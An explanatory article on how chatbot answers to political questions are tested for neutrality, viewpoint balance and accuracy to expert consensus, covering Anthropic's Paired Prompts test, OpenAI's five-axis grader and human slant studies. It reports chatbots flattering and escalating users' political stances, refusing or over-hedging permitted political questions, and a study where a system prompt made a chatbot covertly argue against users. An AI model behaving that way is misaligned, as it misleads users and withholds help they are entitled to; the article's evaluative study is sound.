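# Measuring neutrality and viewpoint balance in chatbot answers, and how it relates to accuracy and expert consensus

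## What do neutrality, balance and accuracy to consensus mean?

Researchers and AI companies test how chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about politics, science and public policy. Some tests check whether a chatbot treats the sides of a dispute fairly, and others check whether what it says is true. A chatbot that gives every view equal space will sometimes give space to a false one. If it instead states only what the evidence supports, it will sometimes look partisan to people who reject that evidence.

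The prompt "Is the climate warming because of human activity?" has an answer. Greenhouse gases, mostly from burning fossil fuels, have caused nearly all of the warming since the nineteenth century, and nearly all climate scientists accept this. A good reply says yes and explains how scientists know. If the reply gave equal space to human causes and to the theory that the sun is responsible, it would mislead readers about the evidence.

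Two people can accept every finding in climate science and still disagree about whether there should be a carbon tax, because one worries more about the fuel bills of poor households and the other about people who will be alive in 2100. Measurement can't settle which concern should matter more, so a good reply sets out the main positions, with the reasons their holders would give, and leaves the choice to the user. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It limits its study of neutral answers to policy questions that depend on values, giving carbon taxes as an example of a suitable topic and the occurrence of climate change as an example of an unsuitable one.

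Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics vary widely with the method of counting. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, puts the range across US surveys at 8% to 40%, depending on the wording. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which about 5.75% of US conversations in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The people in the Pew survey who used chatbots for election information wanted both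 of the things that evaluators try to measure. Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the regional news site Fingerlakes1.com.

### The terms

Neutrality means not favouring one side of a contested question. Every test narrows this definition differently, so interpreting a neutrality score requires knowing which definition the test used. The position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as impartiality between political viewpoints. Stray and colleagues define it by how much people on opposing sides approve of an answer.

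A contested question is one on which an evaluator has decided that more than one position deserves consideration. That decision is a consequential judgment, which the question itself doesn't settle. Viewpoint balance is how fully and fairly an answer presents the competing positions, and slant is the direction in which it leans, such as left or right. An answer can be neutral without being balanced. For example, a chatbot that declines to discuss the carbon tax takes no side, but it also presents none of the competing positions.

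Factual accuracy is whether evidence supports the checkable claims in an answer. A grader can look up the date of an election, but cannot redo the science on the cause of global warming and so relies on expert consensus, a position that nearly all qualified specialists on a question accept. Accuracy to consensus is how closely an answer matches that position, and evaluators use it as a stand-in for truth. False balance, the error in the sun example above, is presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. The usual remedy is due weight, which gives each position space in proportion to its support in reliable sources.

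### Truth, expert agreement and public agreement

Truth, expert consensus and public consensus are easy to confuse. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium causes most of them, and doctors eventually accepted this. A chatbot graded on accuracy to consensus in 1980 would have received full marks for blaming stress and acid, which was wrong. This is a reason for some caution in using expert consensus as a stand-in for truth, but not for abandoning it, because someone who disagreed with specialists on every question would be wrong far more often than right.

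Experts disagree with the public more often than they are wrong. Most scientists who study genetically modified foods judge that those now on sale are as safe to eat as other foods, but large parts of the public in many countries think otherwise. A poll that finds the public split on this shows an evaluator that the subject is politically sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the food is safe.

Public agreement can also exist where expert consensus has no clear meaning. For example, a large majority in a country may support the death penalty. Criminologists can study whether executions deter murder, but their expertise does not cover whether execution is morally permissible. Moral philosophers study that question, and they disagree.

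### Four kinds of question

It is a settled fact that humans are causing the present warming. The question has a true answer, and the evidence is good enough that nearly all specialists accept it. Accuracy to consensus therefore works well as a measure here, and an answer that gives both sides equal weight is misleading.

Whether a large rise in the minimum wage puts many low-paid workers out of work is an open factual question. There is a true answer for any particular rise in any particular place, but economists have studied the question for decades and still disagree about the size of the effect. A good answer reports the range of findings and explains why they differ. Balance here is a form of accuracy, because the evidence points in more than one direction and a chatbot that confidently picked one estimate would misreport the state of knowledge.

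"Would capital punishment be wrong even if it deterred murder?" is a value question. Its wording removes the factual dispute by assuming that capital punishment deters murder. No expert consensus exists on the answer, so a grader can score a response for neutrality but not for accuracy to consensus.

Most political questions, including whether to tax carbon, mix fact and value. How far emissions would fall at a given price and which households would pay most are questions for economists, but whether the gain is worth the cost depends on values. A good answer therefore has to both state findings and set out positions. A crude test of balance can reward false claims. For example, some opponents of the tax might say the warming is natural. If a grader gives credit for repeating each side's arguments at equal length and without comment, the chatbot earns points for passing on that false claim.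 Opponents also have a good case that doesn't depend on it, based on cost, competitiveness and what other countries will do. An answer can give that case in full and still be clear about the cause of the warming.

Some questions are hard to sort into these kinds. Fisher and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing how a chatbot should respond to a political prompt. "Where can I vote?" is easy to classify with the tree, but they say that whether humans cause climate change is harder, because people would answer the tree's sorting questions differently. Evaluators each use their own sorting rules. Stray and colleagues, for instance, picked issues on which US public opinion is most divided.

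### Why no answer is neutral in every respect

Even on a pure value question, a chatbot has to choose words, and its choices can help one side. For example, "carbon tax" and "carbon price" can refer to the same policy, but the word "tax" helps the policy's opponents. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) draws on 26,464 sentences, many from news outlets, and sorts the ways a single sentence can show bias into 38 types. The paper is about journalism, but chatbot answers can show bias in the same ways.

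An answer also has to select what to include. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 US users of ChatGPT ask it the same election questions with and without its memory of their earlier conversations. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Their preliminary reading is that the slant came from what the answers emphasised, which would mean that an answer can lean without using loaded words.

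An answer that presents several positions has to put one first, and some readers will stop there. A developer can vary the order between answers, which balances the system on average, but each answer still puts one side first.

Refusing to answer can also cause problems, as Fisher and colleagues point out. It can keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and a chatbot that refuses one side's requests more often than the other's is biased across its answers as a whole, even if each refusal expresses no view.

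Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that political neutrality is impossible in principle. They write that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political too. In their view, taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. Nobody could verify that an answer was neutral either, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind a decision are hidden. They also see technical obstacles, since people with opinions produce the training data and rate the model's answers during training. And because a language model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

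These arguments apply to different definitions of neutrality. The point about inaction counts against neutrality of effect, where neither side gains from what the chatbot does. It is much weaker against neutrality of treatment, where the chatbot applies the same standards to both sides, whatever the effects. The point about moderate views defeats any test that counts the political centre as zero slant, but not a test that compares the help a chatbot gives to matching requests from left and right. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that a narrower neutrality, in how one justifies a principle, may be possible for those who accept the values underlying it. The safest conclusion is that no answer is neutral under every definition at once, but an answer may still do well under a stated one.

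A 2018 British poll cited by Menzner and Leidner provides independent evidence that perceived neutrality depends on who is judging. In the poll, 41% of left-wing respondents saw a right-wing bias in the BBC, and 50% of right-wing respondents saw a left-wing one.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think neutrality comes in degrees, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a chatbot's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the AI systems in use.

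| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The chatbot gives related information without answering directly | The reply may frustrate, and the chosen facts may hint at a view |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents all reasonable viewpoints | Long answers, disputes over what is reasonable, and a risk of false balance |
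| Single answer | Output transparency | The chatbot labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still sway the reader |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The chatbot responds alike whoever is asking, and treats similar topics alike | No tailoring to the user, and the shared answer may itself lean |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear their existing views back |
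| Whole system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Disclosure leaves the biases in place |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Contradictory answers, and possibly unsafe systems |

Some of these definitions conflict directly. The Algorithms+Elections Project measured a small shift towards the user's own party, which is a failure under uniform neutrality but a modest success under reflective neutrality.

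The paper also gives each approximation a formal definition, in which M(x) is system M's output for prompt x. Refusal is M(x) = ∅, an empty output. Uniform neutrality is M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning the output stays roughly the same given any two sets of background information K and L, such as different user locations. Reasonable pluralism is M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}, where the y's are the m reasonable viewpoints.

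The last formula is difficult to apply because it does not specify how to identify the m reasonable viewpoints. The chatbot has to include "the sun is causing the warming" if that view counts as reasonable, and ruling it out requires somebody to judge the factual question before measuring neutrality. Fisher and colleagues recognise the danger of "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a chatbot could have to use worse sources, even misinformation, to represent each of them.

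The researchers' own trial of the framework, on questions centred on the United States, shows how much the prior judgement matters. They sorted the questions by the kind of answer they wanted, which they acknowledge was subjective. They put questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the group that called for a direct answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 64.6% of these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, set out several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases, which counted as a departure from the desired behaviour. The same response would have counted as a success on ordinary political opinions. Both models are long out of date, but the scoring problem remains. Articles of the Declaration are statements of value, which no experiment can confirm, yet the researchers treated them as settled. Plenty of people would agree with them about, say, slavery,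 so a question can be about values without being contested.

### Graders, system prompts and agreement between judges

These tests produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so evaluators often use an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written instructions. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4o label which approximation each answer used. The Algorithms+Elections Project used two graders from different companies, which rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) with no information about whether ChatGPT's memory had been on.

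A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can change a chatbot's slant without changing the underlying model. Velez and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot whose system prompt told it to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The effect on their opinions was tiny, at 0.034 standard deviations, but they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than people using the unmodified version did. An evaluation result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions. Many audits query a model through its programming interface, so they may miss the system prompt and the memory that shape what ordinary users see.

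Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges, human or machine, reach the same verdict. The simplest measure is a percentage. Fisher and colleagues had two people check a sample of GPT-4o's labels, 15 answers from each set of questions, and report 75% agreement. Percentages flatter the judges when one verdict is much more common than the other, so many researchers prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

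α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders each call 90 of 100 answers "balanced" and 10 "unbalanced", and they agree on 86 answers and disagree on 14. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have disagreed on about 18, so alpha is 1 − 14/18, or roughly 0.2. Both graders consider most answers balanced, but they mostly disagree about which ones are unbalanced. Even a high alpha doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because two language models trained on much the same text can share a slant and misjudge the same answers in the same way.

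## How do tests grade the wording of an answer for neutrality?

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test in which a language model grades chatbots' answers to political prompts. Both companies want chatbots without political bias, but their tests measure different things. Anthropic's grader compares two answers, written for users on opposite sides of an issue, and judges whether one user got better help. OpenAI's grader checks each answer separately for signs of slant. A chatbot can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other even if neither grader makes a mistake.

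### How Paired Prompts works

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduces the Paired Prompts test. It measures even-handedness, which means giving equally helpful answers to matching requests from opposing political sides. For example, one request might be to argue that the United States should tax carbon, and the other to argue that it shouldn't. Anthropic released all the prompts and the grader's instructions with its technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so anyone can rerun the test.

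The researchers split 60 broad subjects from US politics, such as abortion and police reform, into 150 topics. They framed each topic as nine types of task, which makes 1,350 pairs. Some tasks call for a persuasive essay or a funny story that argues for a position. Others ask what research supports the position, or whether the chatbot would support it. The mix matters because a chatbot might explain two positions equally well and still write a much funnier story for one.

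A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2025 run, judges the answers on three criteria, mainly even-handedness. For arguments, it compares the two answers' evidence (statistics, examples, expert testimony) and persuasiveness; for stories, their originality, craft and how engaging they are; and for explanations, their thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

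The "opposing perspectives" criterion measures how far an answer acknowledges counterarguments and uncertainty. The grader rates each answer from 1 (a clear and confident argument) to 5 (so hedged that a reader can hardly find its position). The remaining criterion is refusals. An answer that does the task counts as compliant even if it includes warnings or apologies.

Turning these judgments into percentages takes another step. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. For even-handedness, the grader has to reply with a single letter: A if the first answer is better, B if the second is better, and C if they are similarly helpful. Anthropic reads off the probability that the grader gave to C, written p(C) here, and counts the pair as even-handed if it passes 0.5:

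even-handedness score = (pairs with p(C) above 0.5) ÷ (all pairs)

If the grader gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.12 and C 0.58, the pair passes and counts as much as a pair where C has a probability of 0.99. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, the pair fails, even though C is still the grader's most likely reply.

The Paired Prompts score also doesn't show which side a chatbot favours. A chatbot would score about 95% if it gave left-wing users better help in 68 of the 1,350 pairs, if it gave right-wing users better help in 68, or if it favoured each side in 34. Finding the slant requires counting how often each side got the better answer.

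For hedging and refusals, the researchers add up the probabilities of the ratings that count as a yes (4 and 5 on the hedging scale), average the totals for the two answers in a pair, and apply the same cutoff of 0.5. Averaging hides which side got the caveats. If a chatbot added caveats to every conservative essay and none to the liberal ones, the imbalance would show up only in the even-handedness score, and only if the caveats led the grader to rate the essays as less persuasive.

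The hedging figure is hard to interpret for another reason. Anthropic treats a higher percentage as better, but a 5, the top of the scale, describes an answer that has lost its point. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay would be right to complain about it. The refusal figure has a clearer purpose, because without it a chatbot that declined every request might look perfectly even-handed. Two refusals are about equally unhelpful, so a grader could reasonably answer C. *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, Axios' news report on the launch, described the even-handedness score as including opposing perspectives and refusals, but these are separate figures, and a reader needs all three.

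### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The first published run covered six models, all of them now superseded.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Acknowledges opposing perspectives | Refusals | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | below 31% | below 9% | no |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | near 0% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% | yes |
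| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | below 31% | below 9% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% | yes |

Anthropic regards the top four as similar. The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker than it looks, because the Claude models ran with system prompt instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably, so GPT-5's 89% may not apply to ChatGPT as people used it. Anthropic also corrected Sonnet 4.5's score from 28% in the original post to 35%, so coverage of the launch may still give the old figure.

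Scores stayed in the same range through the spring of 2026, when Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then reported a higher score. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, against 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, so the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Most of the improvement came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

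The card still describes 1,350 pairs and the same three criteria, but it covers each model with and without the system prompt. This improves on the 2025 comparison because readers can now separate the model's own behaviour from the effect of its instructions. The company warns that routine updates to the test shift the scores of older models, so it is safer to compare two models within one system card than across several.

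Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, the company reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that run.

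If the set still has 1,350 pairs, a score of 99% leaves only 13 or 14 failures, too few for the test to distinguish well between a good model and a better one. It is also unclear how much of the rise is real. Genuine improvement is the obvious explanation, since the company trains its models to be even-handed. But the prompts have been public since November 2025, and Mythos 5.1 was trained partly on public web pages, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may have included the test or discussions of it. Nobody has shown that this raised the score, and finding out would require writing new pairs.

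The Stochastic Parrot ran a similar but smaller test, giving 36 of its own mirror-image pairs to Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and two models from other companies. A grader from outside Anthropic judged the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. That is consistent with a score of 99%, but also with a much lower one, because even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. On repeated trials, The Stochastic Parrot found stronger signs of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one pair it retested on Claude.

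A high score also applies only to the situations in the test. The prompts are mainly about current US politics, each conversation is a single short request, and every pair counts equally, however often people ask about its topic. Actual use is rather different. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. Questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue were more common. Requests for funny stories with a political message are presumably rarer than questions about the news, but they count as much in the average as any other type of task.

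### How far the graders agree

A Claude grader might favour Claude models, but the 2025 results show no crude favouritism, since the grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than both Claude models. Anthropic also had two other models regrade a sample covering 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude Opus 4.1's on 94% of pairs and GPT-5's on 92%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, so Anthropic concluded that models are substantially more consistent than people.

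Most pairs are even-handed, which inflates these percentages. Anthropic acknowledges this and also gives Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A kappa of 0.55 with 92% raw agreement implies that chance alone would produce about 82% agreement. The graders therefore gained about 10 of the 18 points possible above chance, which is moderate agreement and much weaker than 92% suggests. If the human graders judged equally lopsided material, their 85% agreement would be only about three points above chance, but the published notes don't include the data needed to check this.

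The researchers suggest using the human figure as the yardstick. It works as a yardstick for consistency. What it can't show is whether the models' verdicts match what people think is fair, because the 85% describes people agreeing with one another, and the company gives no figure for models agreeing with people. (Some tests of neutrality skip the model and ask readers from opposing sides directly.)

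Agreement looks better for whole models than for single pairs. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 gave the tested models even-handedness scores that correlated above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. But six models are a very small sample for a correlation, and one of them, Llama 4, scored far below the rest. If two graders both score Llama 4 that low, their correlation will be high even if they rank the other five differently.

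The graders also disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that researchers read those cases themselves and found two patterns. In some pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. In others, both answers were useful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence and a clearer structure. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs as even-handed when Claude did not.

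Claude's interpretation seems closer to the written instructions, which require the grader to compare evidence and persuasiveness. But two capable models given the same instructions applied different standards for "similarly helpful", so Llama 4's 66% is its score under Claude's stricter interpretation.

The hedging figures depend even more on the grader. GPT-5's token probabilities were not available, so it gave only a rating. The researchers lowered Claude's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 to bring its verdicts on opposing perspectives into line with GPT-5's. This implies that GPT-5 marked many answers as hedging that Claude, at the usual cutoff, did not. The 46% for Opus 4.1 and the 35% for Sonnet 4.5 would presumably have been higher with GPT-5 as the main grader.

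Some of this is unavoidable, because somebody has to decide how strict the test should be. Anthropic gives two extreme examples. If both answers had to place words like "although" at the same point, almost no model would pass. If they only had to be about the same length, a grader would miss cases where one was far more persuasive. Anthropic describes its criteria as a compromise between these extremes, which is reasonable, but a score of 95% is meaningful only relative to the strictness chosen.

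### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts with different political framings: charged liberal, calm liberal, neutral, calm conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The charged versions are loaded prompts, meaning questions that contain hostile wording or a false premise.

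The researchers frame each topic in five ways, so they can see whether a user's tone makes the chatbot's answer less neutral. Under OpenAI's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and use of facts should stay the same.

The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes. The first example in this table is from OpenAI, and the others are invented.

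| Axis | What counts against the answer | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | It dismisses the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | It puts the user's own phrase in scare quotes |
| User escalation | It echoes and strengthens the user's political stance | "You're right to be furious about this tax" |
| Personal political expression | It presents a political opinion as the chatbot's own | "I think the tax is worth the cost" |
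| Asymmetric coverage | It stresses one perspective or omits others, where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side | It lists five costs of the tax and no benefits |
| Political refusal | It declines a political question without a valid reason | "I can't discuss taxes" |

Somebody has to decide which views are "legitimate" before the definition of asymmetric coverage can be applied, which is the same problem as deciding which views are "reasonable" in Fisher and colleagues' formula for pluralism.

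The grader lists the problems it finds on each axis, scores them, and gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Of the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Biased answers usually contained personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. The models rarely refused or dismissed the user.

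All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones across model families. This may be because the models lean left and are more likely to adopt a user's slant when it is liberal. But the published design doesn't ensure that the two charged prompts on a topic are equally provocative. If the liberal ones are harsher on average, they could have a stronger effect even on a model with no lean.

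OpenAI's researchers also wrote reference answers to illustrate the behaviour they want, and used them to refine the grader. Even these answers scored above zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. A score slightly above zero is therefore not evidence of bias, and the 30% improvement is hard to interpret without the reference answers' score. For example, if the reference answers averaged 0.05, a model whose score fell 30%, from 0.107 to 0.075, would have closed more than half of the gap between its score and theirs.

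The company also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics. If 5% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.2% of the political ones, which is still low but twenty times the overall rate.

Outsiders can't check this test as thoroughly as Paired Prompts, because the post includes only sample prompts and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, which isn't enough to rerun it. The post also doesn't report how closely the grader, GPT-5, agreed with people or with other graders. Independent grading would have been useful, since GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested. The company began with US English and says early results suggest the same axes apply in other regions.

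### One pair of prompts under both tests

OpenAI's two charged prompts about the border are useful for comparing the rubrics. One user asks why the country pays for "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The other says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't guarding the border. The comparison below uses three hypothetical chatbots that handle these prompts differently. The verdicts follow from the written criteria, but a real grader might reach different ones.

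| What the chatbot does | Paired Prompts | Five axes |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly with each user, in answers of equal quality | Even-handed, with no refusals and little acknowledgment of opposing perspectives | High bias in both answers, for escalation and asymmetric coverage |
| Gives each user a calm survey of the main positions, but a much fuller one to the liberal user | Not even-handed | Low bias in both answers |
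| Politely declines both requests | Probably even-handed, with two refusals | Some bias in both answers, for political refusal |

A chatbot that agrees with everyone is what Fisher and colleagues would call reflectively neutral, since it mirrors each user's leaning. It passes the main measure in Paired Prompts because it helps users on both sides equally well. OpenAI's grader would catch it. Anthropic doesn't want this behaviour either. Its aims for Claude include avoiding unsolicited political opinions and persuasion, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure whether Claude meets those aims.

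OpenAI's grader doesn't catch the chatbot that gives the liberal user a fuller answer, because each answer is acceptable when read alone. Breaking the scores down by framing wouldn't reveal the unfairness either, since both answers score low for bias. A grader has to see both answers to notice that one user received figures and examples and the other a short outline.

The tests would agree more often on requests that openly ask for one side, such as a persuasive essay against the carbon tax. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage makes an exception for these, so a one-sided essay isn't a fault under either rubric. The tests also differ in the situations they examine, since Paired Prompts contains many such requests, while OpenAI's published examples are all questions. A developer could sensibly use both, because flattery and unequal effort are different failings and a user could encounter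 either.

### Neither test scores truth directly

Suppose the chatbot that surveys the main positions now gives both users equally good surveys, but includes the same invented figure for last year's border crossings in each. The grader still rates the answers as similarly helpful, so the pair counts as even-handed. Both answers also keep their low bias scores, because none of OpenAI's five axes covers false statements.

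Anthropic's criteria include accuracy among the qualities the grader compares in explanations. But the grader only judges whether one answer is better than the other, so equally serious errors in the two answers cancel out. The published method also includes no answer key, so the grader's own knowledge limits which errors it can detect. In arguments, the grader gives credit for "reputable statistics", and an invented number attributed to a government agency can look reputable.

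The grader may not even penalize a contradiction between the two answers. A chatbot could tell one user that a carbon tax would cut emissions by a third and tell another that the same tax would barely reduce emissions. The grader sees both answers, but it is told to judge which is more helpful, and each may be very helpful to the person who asked. Conversely, when research mostly supports one side, an honest chatbot will find better evidence for one request than for the other and may lose points for it.

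OpenAI's researchers write that bias can appear in framing, in the choice of evidence or in style, "even when individual facts are correct". For example, an answer about the carbon tax that listed only job losses and higher fuel bills could be accurate in every sentence and still be heavily one-sided. An answer could also falsely state that the United States has had a federal carbon tax since 2009, then summarise the views of its supporters and opponents fairly. The five axes give the grader no reason to mark that answer down.

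The user invalidation axis covers only language that goes beyond factual disagreement, so a chatbot can tell a user that a premise is false without losing points, as long as it isn't dismissive. However, it gains no points for the correction. A chatbot that didn't correct the false premise would lose points only if the grader decided that its silence reinforced the user's framing, which counts as escalation.

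Both companies say they care about accuracy, and Anthropic tests for it separately. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, within the margin of error, while its even-handedness score without a system prompt rose from 94.9% to 98.3%. The factual test is separate from the 1,350 political pairs, so neither result shows how many of the claims in the model's political answers were true.

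## Can neutrality be measured by asking people on opposing sides?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published evidence that its grader's verdicts match what people think. Three groups of researchers have asked people. One asked which party an answer favours, another whether it represents the reader's view, and the third whether the reader approves of it. All the participants were in the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

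### Perceived slant

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant, the political direction that readers see in an answer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, as Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers and the death penalty. The researchers then removed the models' names and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers head to head. If the names had been shown, a reader who dislikes Elon Musk might have marked down Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations in total, about 18 per person.

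On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw more. This is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance, since Democrats have little reason to complain that a chatbot favours their party. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. When the researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, Grok came out furthest to the left and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, a post on Hall's newsletter Free Systems. All of these models are now out of date.

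An average can hide slants that cancel out. On the researchers' scale, zero means no slant and negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Readers saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

The answers about the death penalty show what readers were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers placed it on the left. They placed an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and readers scored its answer as neutral.

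The researchers also told the models to be neutral. Readers then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and rated the answers as better and more trustworthy. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful", so part of the improvement may have come from tone, and an answer that sounds careful can still leave out one side's best argument.

Readers of all parties gave their highest ratings for quality to answers scored as unslanted, above answers that leaned their own way. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be right, although people who like an answer may be more likely to call it unslanted.

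AI companies use LLM graders in their automated tests, but a good score from one is weak evidence that readers would see an answer as neutral. Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could write more neutrally on request but couldn't assess bias as the human respondents did. Hall also reports in Free Systems that language models' ratings of political bias often diverge from the public's. Claude and GPT-5 may still have applied their own companies' written criteria correctly, since those criteria cover other things.

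Ratings of perceived slant measure only which way an answer leans, so a refusal or an answer that says almost nothing can score well.

### The share of viewpoints an answer represents

The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, use it for the set of reasonable answers to a question, and measure how much of that set a chatbot's answer represents. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, then for model M:

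coverage(M, x) = (viewpoints in W(x) that M's answer represents) ÷ (all viewpoints in W(x))

OvertonScore(M) = the average of coverage(M, x) over all the questions

A score of 1 would mean that every viewpoint on every question was represented. The formula resembles Fisher and colleagues' formula for reasonable pluralism, which did not specify how to find the reasonable viewpoints. This one uses the participants' votes to identify them.

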